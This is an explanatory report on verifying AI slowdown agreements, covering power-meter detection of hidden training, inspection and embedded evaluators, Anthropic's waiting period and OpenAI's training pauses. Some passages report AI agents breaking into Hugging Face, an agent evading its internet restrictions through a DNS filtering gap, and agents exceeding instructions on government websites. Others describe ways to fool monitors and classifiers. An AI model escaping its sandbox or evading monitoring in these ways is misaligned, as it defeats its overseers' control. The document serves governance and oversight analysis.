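Verifiers need a way to detect work that an operator has left out of the record. Any work a chip does uses electricity, which a meter can measure without accessing the data. In 2025 Harack and colleagues wrote that even detailed power readings couldn't reliably show what kind of work was running, though research has moved quickly since then.

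Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training, with some of the training disguised in one of five ways. Kimpson fitted the detection software only to the declared work, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. In a separate test with bursts of training hidden among customer queries, it detected all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work that matched its declaration.

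These are good results for one chip, but a data centre has many. If each of 10,000 chips had its own monitor and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They could respond only when many alarms go off together, since a large training run keeps many chips busy at once. Nobody knows yet how well that would work, because Kimpson tested a single chip running a small model.

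Kimpson summarises two other studies from 2026, in which software learned from labelled examples to distinguish training from inference. The software was right 97% of the time in one study and 98% in the other. Detection fell to between 43% and 88% against some disguises that the software had not seen before, but one team added a second test that raised it to at least 98%.

False positives are also easy to cause. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated five non-training loads with a rhythm similar to training, and all three of their detection rules labelled them as training at least 97% of the time. Two of the rules also missed about half the cases of a real kind of training in which the chips don't keep in step. A detection can show at most that something is running on a training-like schedule.

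Kimpson avoids part of this problem by asking only whether the chip is doing what its operator declared. The monitor raises an alarm for any undeclared work, so the operator has to declare everything, including ordinary software unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the software can learn to accept training as normal. It then misses hidden training but raises no alarms on honest work, so the verifier has no sign that anything is wrong. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recording and regularly run some known training to see whether the monitor reacts. These checks can still fail, since in one test a damaged monitor caught open training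 but missed disguised training.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the think tank RAND, doubt that any single verification method will be good enough and propose six largely independent ones. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each method, once fully built, should be able to verify compliance on its own. The plan covers only large-scale computing, which they define as using thousands of AI chips for several months.

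The Oxford scheme corresponds to the chip features and the network taps. Baker and colleagues develop the sensors further, into a way to account for a site's computing. The verifier estimates from the power readings how much computing the site did in a month, and reruns samples to confirm that the declared jobs were as large as the operator said. Subtracting the declared computing from the estimate gives the amount that is unexplained.

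The share of computing that declared jobs leave unexplained has to be very small. At the rate used in the table, 10,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in a month. If the declared jobs explain 96% of that, the remaining 4% is enough to reach the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. Kimpson reports that a verifier using power readings can put a much tighter upper limit on hidden computing if it can also rerun the declared work.

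One reason to use several layers is that one may catch a breach that another misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three layers misses a certain kind of breach 30% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. They won't fail independently if they share a weakness, such as a single supplier or a corrupt inspectorate. Baker and colleagues say only that the layers are "largely" independent.

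The two groups disagree somewhat about how much verification should rely on people. Harack and colleagues think staff interviews and similar methods are useful as a parallel check, but are too unreliable and raise too many security problems for an agreement to depend on them. Baker and colleagues count them as full layers of verification and note that they are the closest to ready, since a whistleblower programme needs no new technology. The groups mostly agree on the technical side, but their agreement is less reassuring because the field is small and the groups overlap. Miles Brundage is an author of both reports, and Aaron Scher, who led MIRI's draft treaty, is an author of the Oxford one.

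### What engineers have built, and what it would cost

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME in August, reports on a small group of engineers working on this technology. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm in the field, hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. Its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which appeared after the employees' statement in July, describes a pilot system for rerunning work. The system has network taps on a rack of H200s and compares outputs despite rounding differences. The post gives no test results, price or completion date.

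Amodo also describes the work of Lucid Computing, a start-up that has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that others can attack it. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. The field lacks this kind of test most. In Kimpson's experiment, for example, the disguises were fixed in advance, whereas a real cheat would keep adjusting them until they no longer set off the alarm.

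The available cost estimates are rough. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a demonstration version of their gateway would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with little extra for parts. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for Plan A, a proposed US–China deal, would cost single-digit billions of dollars. Even the top of that range is less than 2% of the $517 billion in computing agreements that Anthropic alone entered in eleven months. Rodriguez and Cox also estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Checking the remainder depends on the searches for hidden chips described in the previous section.

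Estimates of how long verification equipment would take depend on what they include. Harack and colleagues think that focused work could design, build and deploy devices outside the chips in as little as several months, but that new features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. In July 2025, they rated rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable at the time but verifiable with a complete system after five years of serious effort, though they also said that a few years might be enough. Work since then has consisted of pilots and laboratory tests.

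David (in Somerville) (2026), who writes as an interested non-expert, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today, before the equipment is ready, would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. On this view, the equipment would be useful mainly because it would let data centres switch back on for permitted work. A pause would then cost much less, and governments might be more willing to agree to one.

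In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya doesn't expect the mere possibility of verification to change governments' choices, because they currently see more to gain from developing AI faster. Cankaya argues for building the equipment now because leaders who suddenly became alarmed would have little time to develop it.

### Could a determined state defeat it?

The people who design this equipment acknowledge its weaknesses. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around all the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. Many of the devices don't exist yet, and few of those that do have faced a serious attack.

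Confidential computing is the closest to ready, because companies already sell it, but it was built to protect cloud customers from ordinary intruders. A government that owns the building and the chips is a much stronger opponent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the feature needs more research before a treaty could rely on it for AI chips. Attackers can sometimes infer protected data from a chip's power use or timing, and if one of its built-in codes becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. Nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so neither China nor the United States could be sure what the other's chip designs contain.

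The neutral data centre would attract spies because both countries' most valuable secrets would pass through it. Harack and colleagues know of no civilian AI data centre that could withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and they think building one would take years of intense work. The scheme depends on both governments sending material to the centre, and either would probably refuse if it believed the centre would leak.

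In principle, cryptographic proofs could replace some of the rerunning. A developer would publish a mathematical proof that a computation ran as described, and nobody else would need to see the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured the computing resources needed to prove inference, light fine-tuning and small-scale training, and found that memory limits how large a job anyone can prove. One of the seven open problems it lists is how to commit to data as it crosses a network, which is the task of the recorders in the Oxford scheme. Proofs of frontier-scale training runs are still some way off.

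The counterargument is that anyone cheating would have to defeat every layer at once for months, and their staff might reveal it. Simple devices such as network taps and power meters don't need cutting-edge manufacturing, so the two sides could build them together in an older factory, or each could install its own and compare the results. They also work with chips that companies have already bought. Governments could install meters, cameras and basic taps first and add the neutral data centre later, with inspectors covering the gaps until then.

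This is a reasonable answer for companies, and for smaller states that can't sustain a long secret effort. It is weaker for the United States and China, which have the best engineers for defeating the equipment and the most to gain from a secret lead. Early equipment would make cheating slower, more expensive and more likely to leak. Whether that is enough depends on how large a secret advance the other side could tolerate, which testing the equipment can't determine.

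### Rules that this equipment can't check

Harack and colleagues are most pessimistic about verifying AI in weapons and other mobile devices used for sensitive purposes. Armies don't want a rival's recording equipment in their drones, and mobile devices can leave the inspected area. They expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to be only partly verifiable even after five years of work. They answer "maybe" on whether agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies could be verified. When one country shares knowledge or chips with another, the equipment can help only a little, because the main danger is what the recipient does with them later.

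The scheme alone can't verify work that uses tools outside the data centre, such as the internet. A rerun can't reproduce a web page that has since changed, and every outside connection is another way to move data in or out. This matters more now than it did in mid-2025 because companies now run their models as agents that search the web and operate other software.

A computer also has to be able to test whether the rule was followed. Software can check that a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP, or that the model a company runs for its own research is one that passed certain tests. It can't check whether the company took adequate time over safety, which pacing requires. Amodo has asked companies and governments which claims they most want to verify, because some of the tools it is building would work for only one claim.

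## Inspectors and evaluators inside AI companies

Someone who reads a company's messages and talks to its staff might find out whether it took enough time over safety, which a power meter can't show. Two proposals from 2026 would put such people inside AI companies. Under the first, whole-lab inspection, the United States and China would each send inspectors into the other's companies. Under the second, a company would invite in outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, and give them roughly the access that its own employees have. Neither government has agreed to whole-lab inspection, but Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators in October.

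### What whole-lab inspectors would look at

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the case for whole-lab inspection. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, suggested the idea. The commentary argues that governments could let each other's inspectors into labs instead of relying on privacy-preserving equipment. Many people who want a slowdown think it has to wait until such equipment can withstand a hostile government.

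Inspectors would have physical access to laboratories and data centres. They could read, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and compute records, so they would see about as much as its head of security. Most of these records already exist. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and constantly save logs of their experiments. Inspectors could also question staff, examine the machines by hand and use AI systems to search the records for anything worth a closer look.

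| Rule | What inspectors would look at |
|---|---|
| AI systems may not do AI research on their own | The jobs that use the most compute, the compute that goes to the company's own use of its models, how long agents work unsupervised, and whether a person approves each training run and release |
| Post-training may not make a model much more capable | The model's test results before and after, and the skills that the training data covers |
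| A data centre may only run finished models | The hardware and the job records |
| The company must be able to shut its AI systems down quickly | The off switch |

Data-centre equipment could check only part of a company's compliance with a slowdown. An inspector who reads the training data can see whether a company is teaching its model to resist manipulation, which a treaty might allow, or to write better software, which it might forbid.

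Checking the biggest jobs first is sensible, but it works better for rules that limit large training runs than for rules that limit research into training methods. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company has a million H100s and its researchers run 500 small experiments at a time, each on 64 chips. Those experiments use 3.2% of the company's compute. Inspectors who worked down from the largest job until they had covered 95% of the compute would catch any big training run, but they might never examine any of the experiments, which could produce a better training method.

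The inspectors would also depend on the company's own monitoring, which may be easier to fool than the commentary suggests. METR's *Updates* describe two tests of companies' systems for monitoring their AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system, and another spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. The systems were meant to catch misbehaving AI, so the results don't apply directly to dishonest managers. But a company that wanted to deceive inspectors would have much longer than three weeks, and it would control the software that writes the logs.

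### Secrets that a rival could read

American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases without learning much about how to build them, but an inspector who reads an AI company's code learns how the company builds its models.

AI Frontiers responds that these secrets are leaking anyway. Researchers move between companies, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat. States can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware before it is delivered. On this view, a rival would soon use stolen methods to catch up with any country that raced ahead, so letting inspectors in would not change much.

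That answer is fairly strong for general ideas, which are hard to keep inside a company for long, but weaker for the details. Theft is slow and patchy, and a spy can get caught, whereas inspectors would have a broad and current view with their host's permission. Anthropic behaves as if it still has secrets worth keeping. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors move faster.

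Sharing methods would also make cheating easier. If one country's methods are a year ahead and it shows them to the other, a secret project in the second country could do the same work with a third of the chips, assuming the rate of progress in MIRI's draft treaty. With fewer chips, the project could use a smaller site, which would be harder to find.

While an agreement held, neither country could openly apply what it had learned from inspections to a forbidden training run. If the agreement collapsed, each would keep the knowledge, and the country that had been behind would have gained more. The commentary also lists sabotage, such as poisoning a rival's training data, among the ways to slow down a country that refused inspection or later withdrew. Inspectors who had spent a year examining the rival's systems would know which parts to target.

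Evaluators face a smaller version of this problem. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by code name. Even so, in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May they probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive and considers both incidents near misses. An inspectorate that held two countries' best methods would attract far more capable attackers.

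### Laboratories that nobody declares

Inspectors can only read the logs of laboratories they know about. AI Frontiers proposes finding the others through chip makers' records, satellite images and electricity use, much as MIRI's draft treaty does.

The commentary expresses confidence that this would work, but the count would again omit smuggled chips. Whole-lab inspection would therefore also need intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and short-notice visits to suspicious sites.

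Inspectors in declared laboratories could help search for secret projects. If a company adopts a new training method and its logs contain no experiments that led to it, the company probably got the method from somewhere else. Inspectors could also ask questions if several senior researchers leave at once and nobody can say where they went. A careful government could avoid leaving either sign by keeping its secret project entirely separate from its best companies, but it would then lose their help.

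### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators had wanted more access for some time. In May, Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, warned that without more access, outsiders and governments might soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. He wanted them to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. He called this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable.

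Anthropic announced the first arrangement on October 15. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space, internal tools, and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face.

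METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto what it publishes. Anthropic can still require redactions in categories it set in advance. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. But Anthropic decides what falls into the categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

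METR can inspect, ask questions and publish its findings, but the announced terms don't allow it to stop a training run or delay a release. If it found something alarming and Anthropic disagreed, its only recourse would be to tell the public.

OpenAI's progress on Altman's promise to do the same is less clear. The company let the two outsiders test its monitoring for three weeks, which is useful but much less than lasting, employee-like access.

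METR has already told the public things that Anthropic's own reports did not. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR could read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

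METR also disagreed with Anthropic about how close the company was to danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The redactions limit what anyone else can do with these findings. In the assessment METR published in November, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories in the October announcement. METR began that work in August, before the new terms, which may explain the difference. The next few reports should show whether the narrower categories change much in practice.

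### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to bank supervision. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year. The examiners read internal documents, question managers and follow decisions as the bank makes them, so they don't have to rely on what it chooses to publish.

The comparison describes the access well. But a bank has to admit its examiners by law, and the agency that employs them can fine it or order it to stop what it is doing. In 2018, after a scandal in which Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 and kept that limit in place for seven years. METR has no such power over Anthropic. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any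 authority METR has.

Even bank examiners with legal powers can grow too close to the bank they supervise. They see its staff every day, depend on them for information and may hope to work there later. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong in its supervision. He reported in 2009 that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks. In 2014 journalists published secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, in which her colleagues hesitated to press the bank about a deal that one of them thought was shady. The New York Fed denied that it had been lenient with Goldman.

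Bank regulators have some defences against this. They can move examiners between banks, and US law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving the regulator before they can work for a bank they have examined. No equivalent law covers embedded evaluators in AI, who work in a much smaller field where the companies can pay far more than a non-profit.

METR does have one advantage over bank examiners, because it publishes its conclusions while people can still argue with them. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, so outsiders may learn only after a collapse that the examiners missed something or were too timid.

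### Who chooses the evaluator

The main doubt about evaluators' independence is that the company being evaluated chooses them. In September more than a hundred researchers and others signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations. The letter says that frontier companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also says that evaluators should keep full editorial control, and that each company should admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree.

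METR appears to meet most of these conditions. Accenture is a harder case because it helps businesses adopt Claude under a partnership that it and Anthropic announced in December 2025. That looks like the kind of commercial relationship the letter warns about.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the conditions overlook the field's closer ties. Many evaluators share donors, who come largely from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. People also move between the evaluators, the donors' foundations and the companies. The chief executive of Guidelight, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In a follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds gaps in the Forum's more detailed standard. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending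 job offers, and the evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the audit.

Evaluators' wish to be invited back is the hardest pressure to remove. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise. For instance, METR offered the companies a "silent exit option". METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it can probably survive without any one company's goodwill, but it can't do this kind of work unless companies give it access.

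METR's record is some evidence against this. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later. So METR will contradict a company on technical questions, and Anthropic has so far tolerated this. Nobody knows how either would respond to a finding that could stop a major release.

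Independent evaluators would also need good evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes, says that reviewers need expertise in the systems they assess and that results are hard to compare when everyone uses different methods. Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, although she works at METR herself. She thinks the companies' safety claims are currently too vague to confirm or refute. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators and spot the ones who are too friendly. Publishing more evidence is sensible, but it conflicts directly with the redactions.

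A law could remove the company's power to end the arrangement. In *send them in*, Leicht wants government to have permanent oversight of the companies through a third-party organisation whose staff read the internal chat, check the logs and talk to executives. He argues that the dangerous decisions may come long before a release, for instance when a company plans a training run. Amodei included embedded evaluators among his five principles for legislation in November. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that badly designed rules could "do more to protect AI companies than people."

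### What a rival could believe

Suppose Anthropic promises OpenAI that it will start no training run above a certain size for three months, and METR then reports that Anthropic kept the promise. OpenAI would have fairly good reasons to believe the report. METR's staff could have read the job records and talked to the people who launch the runs. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so these companies know its methods and how it handles their secrets. If METR had the same access to all the companies, each could be more confident that the others faced the same checks.

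OpenAI would still have to trust METR's judgment, because the details that would convince OpenAI are the ones Anthropic most wants to hide from competitors. This matters less for a promise about the size of a training run, where compliance is a yes-or-no question, than for a promise to take adequate time over safety.

Deliberate deception is a bigger problem. For an early review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) used internal documents that Anthropic supplied, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. Having evaluators work inside the company makes deception harder, but six people can't watch everything, and they can see only what their accounts give them access to.

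The Chinese government would have much less reason to believe the same report. METR is an American non-profit that belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety, and the company it was judging had invited it in. Even if METR was honest, it could know nothing about a classified project elsewhere. The US government would have the same doubts about an evaluator that DeepSeek chose.

A slowdown agreement would depend on evaluators finding that Anthropic had slowed down. Beijing would suspect that Anthropic and Washington wanted it to believe that finding, so it would want to send its own inspectors. A rival state might believe an evaluator's bad news about a company. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is credible partly because it embarrassed a company that was calling for a slowdown.

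## A speed limit on AI that improves AI

METR measured how fast Anthropic is improving its models, and a speed limit would restrain that rate directly. In the second part of his essay on pacing, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed that a company with a significantly more capable new model be required to wait before using it to help build the next one. He suggested that a future law set the wait at 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days.

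### What Anthropic promised

Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds another, and no human takes part or understands the work. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Companies have used models for years on routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data, so a ban on all AI help would stop a lot of ordinary engineering. He intends the waiting period to separate such routine work from full recursive self-improvement. A company could use any model for research once the wait was over, and a qualified government agency could make the wait much longer.

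After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that safety and security teams may use the model from the first day. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the wait is shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days because of pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

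Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the main training run, for its next model. The run will start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. According to The Straits Times, the delay helped the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Parekh adds that over 100 more technical staff are moving from capability work to safety and security, and that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei calls all these steps experiments, so Anthropic can end them when it likes.

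### How much time a wait buys

Suppose a company takes a hypothetical 60 days to build each generation of models and can't start on the next until it is allowed to use the newest one. A required wait before the company may use a new model then adds its full length to every cycle. If a generation takes g days to build and the wait is w days, the company builds 365 / (g + w) generations a year.

| Waiting period | Generations a year, if each takes 60 days to build | Generations a year, if each takes 10 days to build |
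|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 15.2 |
| 60 days | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 2.4 | 3.7 |

The right-hand column shows how the wait limits the speedup from AI that improves AI. AI that got much better at research might cut the building time from 60 days to 10. The company would then go through six times as many generations without a wait, but only about one and a half times as many with a 90-day wait. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop," after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026) quote the phrase and test the idea in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

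The table overstates the effect because it counts generations without measuring how much better each one is. A company that has to wait can save up its improvements. If each generation is 10% better than the last, a company with no wait finishes the year about 79% ahead of where it started. With a 90-day wait, it could get just as far by making each generation 27% better. Researchers can also keep working with the previous model during the wait.

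Gould and Bostock allow for that work by running the waits through a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because the previous AI model is only slightly worse than the new one.

The AI Futures Project published its own estimates in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The two analyses use the same forecasting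 model, so their rough agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are right.

On these estimates, neither wait would gain close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The delay to pretraining would gain even less, a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so a run that starts six weeks late can use the better methods developed in those six weeks.

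The wait might still be useful for examining a new model before it works on the code that trains the next one. METR's study of Anthropic's pace took about eleven weeks, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one.

### What an outsider would have to check

An inspector would first need to know when the waiting period starts, but companies don't finish a model on any particular day. They save copies throughout the training run, put the model through rounds of post-training and often keep updating it afterwards. Anthropic's 14 days begin "after training", so it is unclear whether researchers could use a copy saved the week before training ended.

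Small updates cause a similar problem. Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If a regulator took that to mean a gain of at least 10%, a company could release four updates of 8% each to its own researchers, making the model 36% better without having to wait.

A shared measure of progress would help, and OpenAI has suggested part of one. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that developers would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit would be. Perplexity is easy to compute, but post-training can make a model much better at research without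 improving its perplexity.

It's also hard to define what counts as helping. Suppose a security team, whose work is permitted, uses the new model to repair Anthropic's training software, and the repaired software runs faster. That would speed up development of the next model. The new model could also write practice tasks for post-training, or teach an older model that researchers may use without waiting. A law would have to specify which of these uses it forbids.

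Most of the use that matters happens inside the company. Anthropic's engineers work with Claude whether or not a wait is in force, so an inspector would have to find out which version they were using and for what. Embedded evaluators could check the company's logs. The verification equipment described earlier could rerun samples of the work to confirm that the old model had produced them. Neither method would catch an engineer who asked the new model for an idea during a permitted security job and later tried it out with the old model.

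Trying out an idea may take very little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis of the innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half had needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations. Eight H100s do that much work in 35 hours at the rate MIRI's draft treaty assumes. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a company has to test promising ideas at a scale inspectors are more likely to notice.

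### Twenty-eight ways to check a research ban

Aaron Scher of MIRI, who wrote that paper, listed 28 mechanisms for checking restrictions on research. He had in mind a treaty that bans some AI research outright, so not all the mechanisms suit a waiting period. Five, such as public orders from national leaders to comply, aren't verification in the usual sense but would still make other countries more confident.

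Scher thinks it would be straightforward to introduce whistleblowing, interviews, ordinary intelligence gathering and signed statements from staff. The table sorts the other examples by whether something similar already works elsewhere.

| What the mechanisms target | Number | Examples that could start soon | Examples that need more research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence gathering | Reliable lie detection |
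| Companies that have declared themselves | 12 | Signed statements, resident auditors, record-keeping | AI systems that review code for forbidden research |
| Chips in known places | 5 | Filters like those companies already use on customers' requests | Proof of what data a model was trained on |
| The spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Better security at companies | Proof that a model can't do AI research |

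Signed statements would be the easiest to apply to Anthropic's wait. On day 15, at least five employees from different divisions would sign a declaration that nobody had used the new model for capability research. American chief executives already certify their companies' accounts this way and can face criminal penalties for false statements. Scher thinks a highly competent cheat could get around the requirement, for example by choosing signers who don't know what happened. Rewarding whistleblowers would make such cheating riskier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

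Monitoring what people ask a model to do would match the speed limit more closely, but it is harder. A classifier, software that sorts text into categories, would scan every request to the new model, its answers and its tool use, and flag anything that looked like capability research. Many companies already use classifiers to block forbidden uses, so adding another category would take little work. The company would also have to prove to outsiders that the classifier covered every copy of the model. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so a company could cheat with one unmonitored copy. Engineers could also disguise their requests, as users do now to get past safety filters.

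Scher also proposes reviewing the code of large training runs for new methods. Inspectors could then catch a cheat without finding the secret experiments, because an unfamiliar method would stand out when the cheat tried to use it in a big run on monitored chips. This works well under a research ban, where a new method is itself evidence of a breach. It works much less well under a waiting period, because researchers are still allowed to invent methods with the old model. They could also get an idea from the new model on day 3 and not write it down until day 15.

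Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem for a research ban, and that the problem will get harder once AI does most of the research, because a secret project will no longer need human experts who might reveal it.

### What OpenAI stopped, and who could tell

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time.

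OpenAI then set up stricter monitoring and a rule for pausing runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they have to pause the run. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers.

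On September 20 an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. ChatGPT and the paid service for developers kept running. OpenAI said it would abandon the affected run and start a new one with more alignment work.

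During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, gives the dates of the pause as September 20 to October 1.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed that the training stopped, and public reports leave the starting date unclear. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, wrote that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites over the summer. In November, OpenAI gave a date five days earlier. Satellite images or power readings from outside the data centres would have done little to confirm the pause, because customers were still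 using ChatGPT. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. It had said it would do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards."

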